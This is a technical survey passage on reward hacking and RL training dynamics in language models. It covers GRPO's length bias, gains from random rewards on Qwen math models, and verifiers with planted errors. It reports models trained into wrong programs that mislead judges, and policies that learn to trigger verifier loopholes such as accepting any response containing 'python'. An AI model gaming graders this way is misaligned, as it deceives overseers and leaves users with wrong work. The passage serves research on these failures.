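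"Learned to mislead" may also overstate what happened. The judges mostly relied on a few simple tests, and training rewarded programs for passing simple tests. Wrong programs that pass them would fool more judges even if the model had learned nothing about persuasion. In one example from Wen and colleagues, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, against 58.3% for the original model's program, yet it passed every test the judge wrote. But they also report that the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complex control flow, which made them harder to read.

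To separate these explanations, investigators could have judges evaluate wrong programs from before and after training that pass the same simple tests. If the judges still accepted the later programs more often, something besides success on those tests, such as poor readability, must be misleading them. Investigators could also retrain with two randomly chosen tests per problem instead of the two easiest. If judges then accepted wrong programs much less often, the use of easy tests would be a large part of the cause. If they accepted them just as often, the small number of tests would be a more likely cause.

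## Growing answer length when the reward ignores length

When developers train a model on mathematics with a verifier that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model's answers often grow much longer, even though length earns no reward. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, one trained only to continue text. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek linked the growth to the model learning to think for longer and solve harder problems.

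*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that another cause is the loss function of GRPO, the algorithm behind R1-Zero, which favors long wrong answers over short wrong ones. Longer answers may also be right more often, in which case training with any sensible loss would make answers longer.

Answers often grow longer during training, but not always. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), every trained model's answers to a set of mathematics problems averaged between 433 and 557 tokens, close to the base model's 466. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, answers became shorter during training.

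### How the loss weights each token

For each question, GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers with lengths $L_1, \dots, L_G$ in tokens and rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$. Answer $i$ has the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)},$$

and its token $t$ contributes

$$m_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big).$$

GRPO averages these contributions over the tokens of each answer and then over the group, and it maximizes the expected result:

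$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}m_{i,t}\right)\right].$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. It starts at 1, so at the start of an update each token in answer $i$ has a weight of $A_i/L_i$, multiplied by the factor $1/G$ that all answers share. Clipping limits the ratio's influence as it moves away from 1, which matters more in the next case.

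Suppose two wrong answers, one with 100 tokens and the other with 1,000, both have an advantage of −1. Dividing by length gives each token a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one. Training pushes down the short answer ten times as hard per token, so among wrong answers, probability shifts toward the long ones. If both answers were right and had an advantage of +1, the weights would be +0.01 and +0.001, and training would favor the short one. The ordinary policy gradient doesn't divide by length, so it would give every token in these answers a weight of −1 or +1.

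Even on a hard training set, where most answers are wrong, the total push on wrong answers equals the total push on right ones, because the advantages in each group sum to zero. If one answer in eight is right, it has an advantage of about +2.65, and each of the seven wrong ones has about −0.38. If every answer is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the group has no effect. This is an objection to the argument in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) that the division should lengthen answers overall on such a training set.

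Whether answers grow longer overall depends on which answers are short. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff*, estimate the pressure on length by counting tokens. An answer contains one token that ends it, and training that makes this token more likely shortens answers. Making the other tokens more likely lengthens them. Without the division by length, the net pressure from a group is proportional to

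$$\text{mean length of right answers} - \text{mean length of wrong answers}.$$

If the same count includes GRPO's division, the net pressure is instead proportional to

$$\text{mean of } \tfrac{1}{L} \text{ for wrong answers} - \text{mean of } \tfrac{1}{L} \text{ for right answers}.$$

The two can have opposite signs, as in this group of four answers:

| Answer | Length in tokens | Advantage | Weight per token after the division |
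|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 400 | +1 | +0.0025 |
| Right | 400 | +1 | +0.0025 |
| Wrong | 100 | −1 | −0.01 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 |

The wrong answers average 550 tokens and the right ones 400, so the undivided loss shortens answers. GRPO lengthens them because it penalizes the 100-token answer most strongly. A hard training set can therefore make answers longer if short attempts at its questions usually fail. If right and wrong answers had the same range of lengths, GRPO would still lengthen the wrong ones and shorten the right ones, but these effects would cancel in the overall average.

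Han and colleagues conclude from their formula that reward hacking on length "does not occur" in GRPO. Their version of GRPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead of by each answer's own length, so the conclusion doesn't apply to the original GRPO loss.

### Dividing by the spread of the rewards

GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ when a share $p$ of the answers is right. If half the answers are right, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the division doubles the advantages. If one in eight is right, it is about 0.33 and the division roughly triples them. Questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong therefore gain influence relative to the rest. Liu, Chen and colleagues call this a difficulty bias.

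Dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards can make answers longer, even though the standard deviation doesn't depend on length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) describes a test on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Early in training, the model earned only 0 or 0.1 per answer. An even split between those two rewards has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the division multiplied the advantages by 20. With the division, answers grew faster and remained longer than without it, while the reward stalled.

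Two more runs kept the division but used only part of the data. Length changed as it had in the run with the division when the model learned only from answers with negative advantages, and as it had in the run without the division when the model learned only from answers with positive advantages. The growth therefore came from pushing down poor answers very hard. However, a twentyfold change in update size is extreme, and with rewards of 0 and 1 the factor is usually between 2 and 4.

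### The test with both divisions removed

Liu, Chen and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". They divided by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of by each answer's length. They used each loss to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on competition mathematics, then tested the resulting models on five benchmarks.

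At first, answers grew longer under both losses as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, GRPO's answers kept growing, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On the benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model with additional training on mathematical text showed a similar difference in length.

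This is good evidence that the two divisions caused some of the late growth, and that much of the added text did not improve accuracy. But the early growth also occurred without the divisions, so it must have had another cause.

The lengths of R1-Zero's own answers also suggest another cause. Liu, Chen and colleagues compared it with its base model on 500 mathematics questions and measured answers in characters:

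| | Base model | R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Wrong answers | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

The division by length should lengthen wrong answers and shorten right ones, yet both grew about eightfold. Habits learned from wrong answers may have spread to right ones, since the model writes each answer before it is graded. The right answers also came from different questions before and after training, and R1-Zero probably answered some harder questions correctly, which took more work. Even so, a bias toward long wrong answers is not enough to explain these figures.

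Other projects had reproduced the growth with PPO, but those reproductions can't serve as a control for testing whether dividing the loss by length causes it. Although PPO's objective doesn't divide by length, Liu, Chen and colleagues read the code of five popular PPO implementations and found that all five did.

### Tests that isolate the length term

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compared dividing by each answer's length, as GRPO does, with dividing by the total number of tokens in the group. The second method gives every token in the group equal weight for a given advantage. Both versions still divided by the standard deviation, so this comparison tests the length term more cleanly than comparing GRPO with Dr. GRPO.

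The result depended on the starting model. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, training with GRPO was unstable, and wrong answers became much longer than right ones. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to write long reasoning, training was stable under both losses. Nohara and colleagues attribute the difference to how much answers to the same question varied in length. At the start of training, the standard deviation of those lengths was 110% of the mean for the first model and 45% for the second. When lengths vary more, the weights differ more, so the division has a larger effect.

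They also found that a setting unrelated to length could reverse the trend. Using the equal-weight loss, they first collected answers to 512 questions at a time and updated the model on 32 of those questions per step, so later steps used answers from an outdated policy. Answers became shorter and test scores fell. When they instead collected answers to 64 questions and used them all in one step, answers grew longer throughout training and test scores held steady. Answers can therefore grow longer without the per-answer division.

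Liu, Yin and colleagues removed the length term from a related algorithm, GSPO, and answers became longer instead of shorter. GSPO calculates one probability ratio per answer and clips whole answers at a time. In practice, its settings clip more wrong answers than right ones, so right answers dominate the update, and dividing by length favors shorter ones. The corrected algorithm, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's loss by its length to cancel the division. Average answer length rose from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens for one model and from 6,757 to 11,014 for another, and accuracy improved for both.

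They state that the bias is "not very significant" for GRPO because the pushes on right and wrong answers roughly balance. The sum of the advantages supports this as a first approximation, but they did not test it by removing the term from GRPO. Their rewards also penalized answers close to the maximum length, so they did not entirely ignore length.

The training questions also affected answer length. When Liu, Yin and colleagues used GSPO with one set of visual reasoning problems, answers became shorter. When they kept the same loss but added a set of harder mathematics problems, answers grew longer.

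### Learning from wrong answers

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the loss is the main reason answers grow. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown with GRPO. Its wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer, while its right answers grew only slightly. When they trained the model only on its right answers, answer length stayed fairly constant.

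This pattern fits the loss explanation better than R1-Zero's does, but the experiment has no run with the length term removed. Discarding wrong answers removes everything the model learns from failure, not only GRPO's weighting of it. The model also gave fewer wrong answers as training went on. If the questions still unsolved at the end were the hardest, their answers might have been longer from the start. Tracking length on a fixed set of questions the model never solves would rule this out.

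Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, trained a model on only its right answers or only its wrong ones, then repeated both runs with the unbiased loss. They reported scores instead of lengths, but they tested each model with a normal token limit and with a limit of 8,192. A model that writes longer answers should lose more points under the tighter limit. The table shows the points lost on two mathematics competitions.

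| Training data and loss | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers only, GRPO | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| Right answers only, GRPO | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Wrong answers only, unbiased loss | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Right answers only, unbiased loss | 3.7 | 2.6 |

Under GRPO, the model trained on wrong answers lost 1.5 points more on AIME and 2.4 more on AMC than the model trained on right answers. With the unbiased loss, the differences were 1.2 and 1.7. If the points lost reflect answer length, most of the difference between learning from right and wrong answers remains after removing the bias. AIME has only 30 questions and AMC only 83, so this is weak evidence at best.

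### How much of the growth the loss explains

Removing GRPO's divisions also changes how far each update moves the policy, which complicates the Dr. GRPO result. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is never more than 0.5, so no longer dividing by it cuts every advantage at least in half. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge and Liang, 2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation acts as an adaptive step size. *VL Norm* (2025) adds that under GRPO's division by length, updates shrink as answers grow. An optimizer such as Adam can cancel a constant change in scale, but not one that varies between questions or during training.

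Dr. GRPO's answers might therefore have stayed shorter partly because the policy had moved less. Its accuracy kept up with GRPO's, which counts against this, but two policies can be equally accurate at different distances from the starting model. To settle the question, investigators could train with each division present or absent, try several learning rates for each of the four combinations, and compare answer lengths at equal KL divergence, but none of these studies did so.

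A placebo reward, made by shuffling the rewards within each group, would not reveal the effect of dividing the loss by length. An answer's advantage would have no relation to its length or content, so the training updates would cancel on average with or without the division. If answers did not grow under shuffled rewards, that would therefore not rule out the division as a cause of the original growth.

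On current evidence, the loss explains part of the growth, mainly late in training and among wrong answers. Its share seems larger when a model's answers to the same question vary widely in length. The loss can't explain growth under losses without the division, and nobody has measured its share for R1-Zero.

The rest of the growth isn't necessarily better reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that the base model behind R1-Zero already wrote remarks such as "wait" and rechecked its work before any reinforcement learning. They also sampled 100 answers to each question from R1-Zero. For nearly half of the questions, the answers in which the model reconsidered its work were no more accurate than the others.

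Nohara and colleagues' results suggest that extra length helps up to a point. They varied answer length by training models with length penalties of different strengths. On AIME 2024, one model reached 24.7% accuracy with answers of about 6,600 tokens, but 19.5% without a penalty, when its answers exceeded 12,000 tokens. On the harder AIME 2025, the same model's accuracy rose with length across the whole range, from 13.3% to 21.5%.

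### Whether this is reward hacking

If the true reward is the share of right answers, this growth is generally not reward hacking. In the Dr. GRPO experiment, training reward and accuracy rose together. A wrong answer scores 0 at any length, so padding it doesn't increase the reward. The verifier is close to the true reward, and even a perfect verifier would not remove the division by length. The excess length is therefore an effect of optimizer dynamics.

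The conclusion can change if the designers also want to limit answer length. The true reward would then be accuracy minus a penalty per token, and it could fall while the verifier's reward rose. That would meet the working definition of reward hacking, and it would have two causes. The reward omits the length penalty, which is misspecification, and the loss pushes the policy toward longer answers.

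The cause of the growth affects which fix to try. A developer who blames the reward might add a length penalty, which risks losing useful reasoning. If the growth is mostly in wrong answers and continues after accuracy levels off, it makes sense to remove the division by length first and leave the reward unchanged.

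## Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

Developers can use a placebo reward to test whether the real reward caused a model's score to rise during training. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, using GRPO and a reward of 1 or 0 assigned to each answer by coin flip. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

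Correct rewards raised accuracy by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than the coin-flip placebo did, so the other 21.4 points need another explanation. Without the placebo, a reader would credit the whole gain to the correct rewards. Rewarding any answer that put a result in a box, right or wrong, raised accuracy by 13.8 points. This was less than the placebo's gain, but without that comparison it would have looked like a success. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using such rewards as diagnostic controls.

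The coin-flip run serves here as a control. It isn't reward hacking, because no answer earns more than another on average, so the proxy reward can't rise. A control has to use the same model as the run it is compared with, because the effect of random rewards varies between models. When Shao and colleagues trained two OLMo models, correct rewards clearly raised accuracy, but random rewards left it roughly flat. Llama models also gained little from random rewards, and some got worse.

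### How clipping could favor likely answers

Shao and colleagues' main explanation is GRPO's clipping, which in their experiments set limits 20% above and 20% below each token's probability when the model wrote the answer. Under coin flips, every answer has an average advantage of zero, so without limits the upward and downward pushes on a token would cancel on average. Clipping can upset this balance:

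1. The model writes a batch of answers and then makes eight updates on them. After the first update, token probabilities have already moved.
2. If a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, a positive advantage no longer pushes it up, but a negative one still pushes it down. On average, the token now moves down.
3. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches this upper limit at 0.024. A token with a probability of 0.85 would reach it at 1.02, which is impossible, so the upper limit never holds it back.

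The upper limit therefore restrains rare tokens more than common ones, so probability should shift toward what the model already tends to write. The lower limit has the opposite effect because it stops a token's probability from being pushed down too far. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that under random rewards, the lower limit makes a policy's choices more varied and the upper limit makes them less varied. The net effect depends on which limit the tokens reach more often.

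Favoring common behavior raises accuracy only if that behavior works well. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 percentage points, or roughly half of the gain.

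Shao and colleagues also increased the use of code directly, by making the untrained model begin with a sentence about using Python. This raised its accuracy by 15 points, but the same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. The results help explain why models respond so differently. They are also good evidence that a shift toward code can produce much of the gain, though they don't show that clipping caused the shift.

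### Removing the clipping

To test whether clipping was responsible, Shao and colleagues removed its effect by deleting it from the loss, enlarging the batch used for each update, or collecting fewer answers at a time. The last two methods leave only one update per set of collected answers, so the model's probabilities have not changed when that update is computed, and clipping never applies. Random rewards made the model write more code and raised its accuracy when clipping was active, but the researchers found no robust improvement without it.

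Changing the batch sizes also cut the number of updates to an eighth, which alone may explain why the policy did not change. Deleting clipping from the loss is the cleaner test, but those runs varied enormously between seeds, and some reached high accuracy. In 2025, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work, but their February 2026 abstract presents clipping as the explanation.

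*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with the same model and most of the same settings. Runs without clipping often improved, while some runs with clipping got worse. With tighter limits of 15% and 10%, some runs failed, and the successful ones reached about 70% accuracy regardless of the limit. Clipping made the policy's choices less varied and removing it made them more varied, but accuracy could rise in either case.

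Both teams saw gains without clipping, so an individual run can improve without it. They disagree about how often such gains occur, and finding out whether clipping raises the average would take many more seeds.

Chen and colleagues also derive a bound on the effect of the upper limit, which affected about one token in a thousand in their runs. With their settings, the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the limit's correction. They conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

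The bound alone doesn't establish this. Under coin flips, the larger part pushes in a random direction at each update and mostly cancels over time, while a bias keeps pushing the same way. After $n$ updates, random pushes of size 17 add up to about $17\sqrt{n}$, and steady pushes of size 1 add up to $n$. The steady total is larger once $n$ exceeds $17^2 = 289$, and 300 training steps of eight updates each make 2,400. The true bias may be much smaller than the bound allows, so this calculation doesn't show that the clipping explanation is right either, and the training runs are better evidence.

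### Memory of the test problems

Another explanation is that Qwen saw the test problems during pretraining, and that almost any kind of training helps it recall the answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model completed any problem exactly on a benchmark released in May 2025, after the Qwen model was released.

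The results on two mathematics competitions fit this explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 20% of the problems from AIME 2024, and random rewards raised its score there by 10.2 points. It could complete none from AIME 2025, where the rewards other than correct ones changed its score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. But both sets of problems are small, and they may differ in difficulty.

Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that Qwen could not have memorized by combining random numbers and operations. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, correct rewards steadily improved its performance. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They conclude that the gains on MATH-500 came from Qwen's memory rather than its mathematical ability.

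The first experiment leaves little doubt that Qwen had memorized many of the problems. The second doesn't show that memorization caused the gain, because the new problems are also of a different type. They ask for the decimal value of a long expression, while MATH-500 covers subjects such as algebra and number theory, so a habit that helps on MATH-500 may not help on them. *Mirage or Method?* suggests that such surprising effects depend on whether the model can already solve the task, as measured by how often at least one of several attempts is right. An explanation based on the model's existing ability could therefore also predict no gain on unfamiliar arithmetic.

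*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards make Qwen abandon reasoning and retrieve stored answers. Anyone with the trained model could test this without further training by dividing MATH-500 into the 273 problems that Qwen can complete from memory and the 227 that it can't, then measuring the gain on each group. If the gain were just as large on the second group, recall of exact problems couldn't be the main cause. The groups would have to be matched for difficulty, since famous problems may be easier as well as more likely to be memorized.

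### A starting score that was too low

Some of the measured gain may come from underestimating the untrained model's ability. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard text placed around a question, sharply lowered the untrained model's accuracy. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought the model back to the accuracy it had reached without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by Shao and colleagues, reports that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 19.4 points without any training.

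Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results for the same models. They argue that a trained model should at least outscore the untrained model with better prompting. Graphcore Research's summary of *Spurious Rewards* estimates that a fairer baseline would reduce every gain by about 15 points, leaving about 5 points for random rewards and 15 for correct ones.

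This problem affects the comparison with the placebo less, because both runs start from the same score and any error in it cancels. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the study's first release reported gains of 15.8 points for random rewards and 24.6 for correct ones. Both gains are well below the later figures, but they differ by 8.8 points, close to the later difference of 7.7.

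A low starting score explains why the model had room to improve, but not how random rewards moved it to a better habit. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues argue that random rewards don't do this reliably. In their experiments, two simpler algorithms, RLOO and REBEL, improved performance with correct rewards but left it flat with random ones. With random rewards, PPO and GRPO could raise or lower performance considerably. They also tested GRPO on a bandit problem, a choice among options with no language or reasoning. GRPO came to favor the options that were more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, did not.

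The bandit result supports the idea that GRPO itself favors common behavior. It doesn't show that clipping is the cause, because GRPO also differs from REINFORCE in other ways, such as dividing advantages by the spread of the group's rewards.

### Why stronger models might benefit

Chen and colleagues offer a different account, in which random rewards do less harm to models that are already accurate. Suppose a model writes $G$ answers to a question and $n_c$ of them are right. With correct rewards, the right answers would together score $n_c(1 - n_c/G)$ above the group average. Coin flips reward some wrong answers and deny rewards to some right ones. Chen and colleagues call the resulting shortfall in that total the damage, $\Delta$, and show that

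$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\Delta) = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{4G}.$$

If 8 of 16 answers are right, the average damage is 4, with a standard deviation of 1. If 14 are right, the average is 1.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.66. This fits the reported observation that accuracy fluctuates less during training when a model starts out stronger.

But the average damage equals the entire advantage that correct rewards would have given, so right answers gain nothing on average, however accurate the model is. The damage is smaller for a strong model only because correct rewards would have added less. The formulas also give the same result for 2 right answers as for 14. Chen and colleagues break this symmetry with a further theorem, which shows that for stronger models, a smaller share of the damage comes from cases where rewarded wrong answers outnumber unrewarded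 right ones. That theorem still describes how a loss is divided, so the analysis can explain why random rewards harm strong models less, but not why their accuracy would rise.

Their experiments show that gains aren't confined to Qwen2.5-Math. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps without clipping, before training collapsed. It also improved with clipping. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, made early gains when trained on AIME problems.

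These results are weaker evidence against memorization than Chen and colleagues suggest. QwQ comes from the same developers as Qwen2.5-Math. In the main text, Chen and colleagues write that the distilled Llama's base and teacher models both show contamination on MATH-500, but in the appendix they describe Llama as uncontaminated. Reasoning models also write long answers, so some of the gain could come from finishing more of them within the token limit. Counting unfinished answers before and after training would test this.

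### When gains depend on the seed

Random rewards could raise accuracy in many runs even if they don't push the model toward better answers on average. Random updates might make Qwen's use of code drift, with no preferred direction, until it writes code either always or never. Undirected drift leaves the average unchanged, so if Qwen starts with code in 65% of its answers, about 65% of runs would end with code in every answer and 35% with code in none. If the accuracy of each kind of answer stayed the same, most runs would gain about 11 points and the rest would lose about 21, leaving the average accuracy across runs at 49.4%. A researcher with only one or two runs would probably report that random rewards work.

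Real training is more complicated, but Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical analysis that also predicts drift when a verifier's verdicts carry no information, unlike those of a noisy verifier that is right more often than chance. The average over many seeds is therefore more informative than the best run.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used random rewards to train many checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model with published versions from throughout its training. They ran several seeds per checkpoint and tested on newly generated arithmetic word problems. Early checkpoints gained almost nothing. The first checkpoint from mid-training, a later phase that uses more curated data, started at 13.5% and gained 26.8 points on average. Most of that gain came from four of its eight runs, which reached 59% to 77.5%.

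Across twelve checkpoints from the same phase, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three. Picking the best checkpoint therefore exaggerates the effect. Still, memory of the exact test problems can't explain gains on newly generated ones.

Mao and colleagues also tested whether the accuracy of the sampled answers determines the gain, as Chen and colleagues' account implies. They took the last checkpoint before mid-training and the first one during it, saved answers from each, and assigned random rewards to those answers. They trained both checkpoints on both sets of answers, 16 times each. With the later checkpoint's answers, the earlier checkpoint gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. With the earlier checkpoint's answers, the gains were 0.6 and 4.5 points, respectively. Both checkpoints learned from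 the same answers and rewards within each set, so something about the later checkpoint other than the accuracy of the answers made it gain more.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. The accuracy of one OLMo-2 checkpoint on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in all 32 runs. Random tokens contain no mathematics to practice, so in the successful runs the model probably learned a better way of answering, such as working in steps or finishing in the required format. Mao and colleagues accept that the mechanism may be this superficial.

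### Why the studies don't yet contradict one another

The studies disagree in their conclusions, but they mostly tested different things. The table shows where random rewards helped.

| Study | Gains under random rewards | No reliable gain |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B; Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, more slowly | Most Llama and OLMo models |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | The same model on generated arithmetic; Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
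| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled Llama, QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B; Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on AIME problems |
| Mao and colleagues | Some mid-training checkpoints of OLMo-2 | Earlier checkpoints and most mid-training ones |

Oertell and colleagues used different training problems from Shao and colleagues, a learning rate one-fifth as large, smaller batches and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. A lower learning rate changes probabilities less, so clipping has less effect. Their flat or falling scores therefore don't refute the gains that others found under different settings.

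Prompts are another possible cause of the differences. Qwen Pilot (2026), a report from a team at Alibaba, finds that reasoning is more stable when the prompts resemble those from a model's earlier training. It is also unclear which prompts Shao and colleagues used. Chen and colleagues say the prompts left out the instruction to put the answer in a box, but *Spurious Rewards* describes using Qwen's official system prompt, which includes it.

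One crossed experiment could settle most of this. It would train Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a Llama model with random or correct rewards, with or without clipping, and with either the official prompt or whichever prompt works best before training. That makes 16 combinations. The number of updates would have to stay the same when clipping is removed. Every trained model would then take two tests, MATH-500 and a set of newly written problems on the same subjects and of the same difficulty. The explanations predict different results for the average gain under random rewards:

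| Main cause | Without clipping | On new problems | With the best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Disappears | Remains | Remains if useful habits are still underused |
| Memory of the test | Remains | Disappears | May shrink |
| A poor prompt | Remains | Remains | Disappears |
| Undirected drift | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero |

The experiment needs all the combinations because two causes could interact. For example, a poor prompt might leave the model with an underused habit, which clipping might then strengthen.

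Ten seeds per combination would mean 160 runs, or about 31,000 GPU-hours if each run took about 24 hours on eight GPUs, as in Shao and colleagues' experiments. If accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 15 points, the estimated effect of clipping under random rewards, averaged over both models and both prompts, would have a standard error of about 3.4 points, which is small enough to detect a 10-point effect. An estimate from a single pair of runs would have a standard error of 21 points.

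## Planted loopholes in automatically checked tasks

In the cases so far, someone noticed a hack and worked backward to its cause. Researchers can also start with a verifier that marks answers correctly, deliberately add an error, and train a model against the flawed verifier. They then know the true reward exactly and can change the error, the updates or the starting policy separately.

### Errors the policy cannot predict

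A verifier can accept a wrong answer, which is a false positive, or reject a right one, a false negative. Suppose it makes these errors at random, so that they depend only on whether the answer is right. A right answer then earns an average reward of 1 − FNR, where FNR is the share of right answers it rejects. A wrong answer earns FPR, the share of wrong answers it accepts. The difference is

$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}.$$

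If a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones, right answers receive an average reward of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2. The difference, J, is 0.5, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier. J is zero if the verifier decides by coin flip, and negative if wrong answers receive more reward on average than right ones.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this does to GRPO in a simplified model with one question. If $p$ is the share of wrong answers, it falls at a rate proportional to

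$$\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The sign of J therefore sets the direction of learning, and its size affects only the speed. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems with random errors, accuracy rose for positive J and fell for negative J.

They estimate that training with a J of 0.5 takes about twice as many steps. This estimate is right for the verifier above when half the answers are wrong, because $\sigma$ is then about 0.5 with or without the verifier's errors. When only 10% of answers are wrong, $\sigma$ is 0.30 for a perfect verifier and 0.48 for this one, so learning runs at about 31% of the normal speed. Noise can therefore lower the final score of a fixed-length run, even if unlimited training would reach the same score as training without noise.

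Models can tolerate a lot of this noise. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics with PPO, reversing the rewards for every answer to randomly chosen questions. With 40% of questions reversed (J = 0.2), accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with a peak of 75.9% without reversals. With 50% reversed (J = 0), training collapsed.

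The 50% run also serves as a placebo. Its collapse shows that the gain at 40% didn't come from training on just any reward, as some gains in other Qwen models did. The model also couldn't have memorized which questions had reversed rewards, because the 150 steps shown covered at most a third of the training questions.

Lv and colleagues suggest that the model still learned because wrong answers often contain useful reasoning. That explanation may be right, but a positive J already predicts the result. The formula is less accurate for Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy fell to zero with 30% of questions reversed, even though J was still 0.4 and learning should only have slowed. The formula describes an average over unlimited samples, and a model that seldom finds a right answer may not recover from an unlucky run of samples.

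How the errors are grouped also matters. Gupta and Joshi report that reversing every verdict in up to 15% of the groups of answers lowered performance by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain this. If all eight answers to a question are wrong and the verifier reverses all eight verdicts, the rewards are still equal, so every advantage is still zero. If it reverses only one, that wrong answer gets a large positive advantage.

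Wrong answer keys may do more harm than random reversals. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) reports a study in which wrong keys lowered test accuracy by over 9%. The study also found that earlier training data described as entirely wrong contained many right answers. Gupta and Joshi note that the study's wrong labels were the model's own mistakes, so the errors favored particular answers and weren't random.

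### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors with errors that depend on what the response contains. The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model started at about 21% and reached these accuracies:

| Verifier used in training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% |
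| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% |

Checking each answer many times and averaging the verdicts would remove the random errors but not affect the word triggers, so the errors are estimation noise and the triggers are misspecification.

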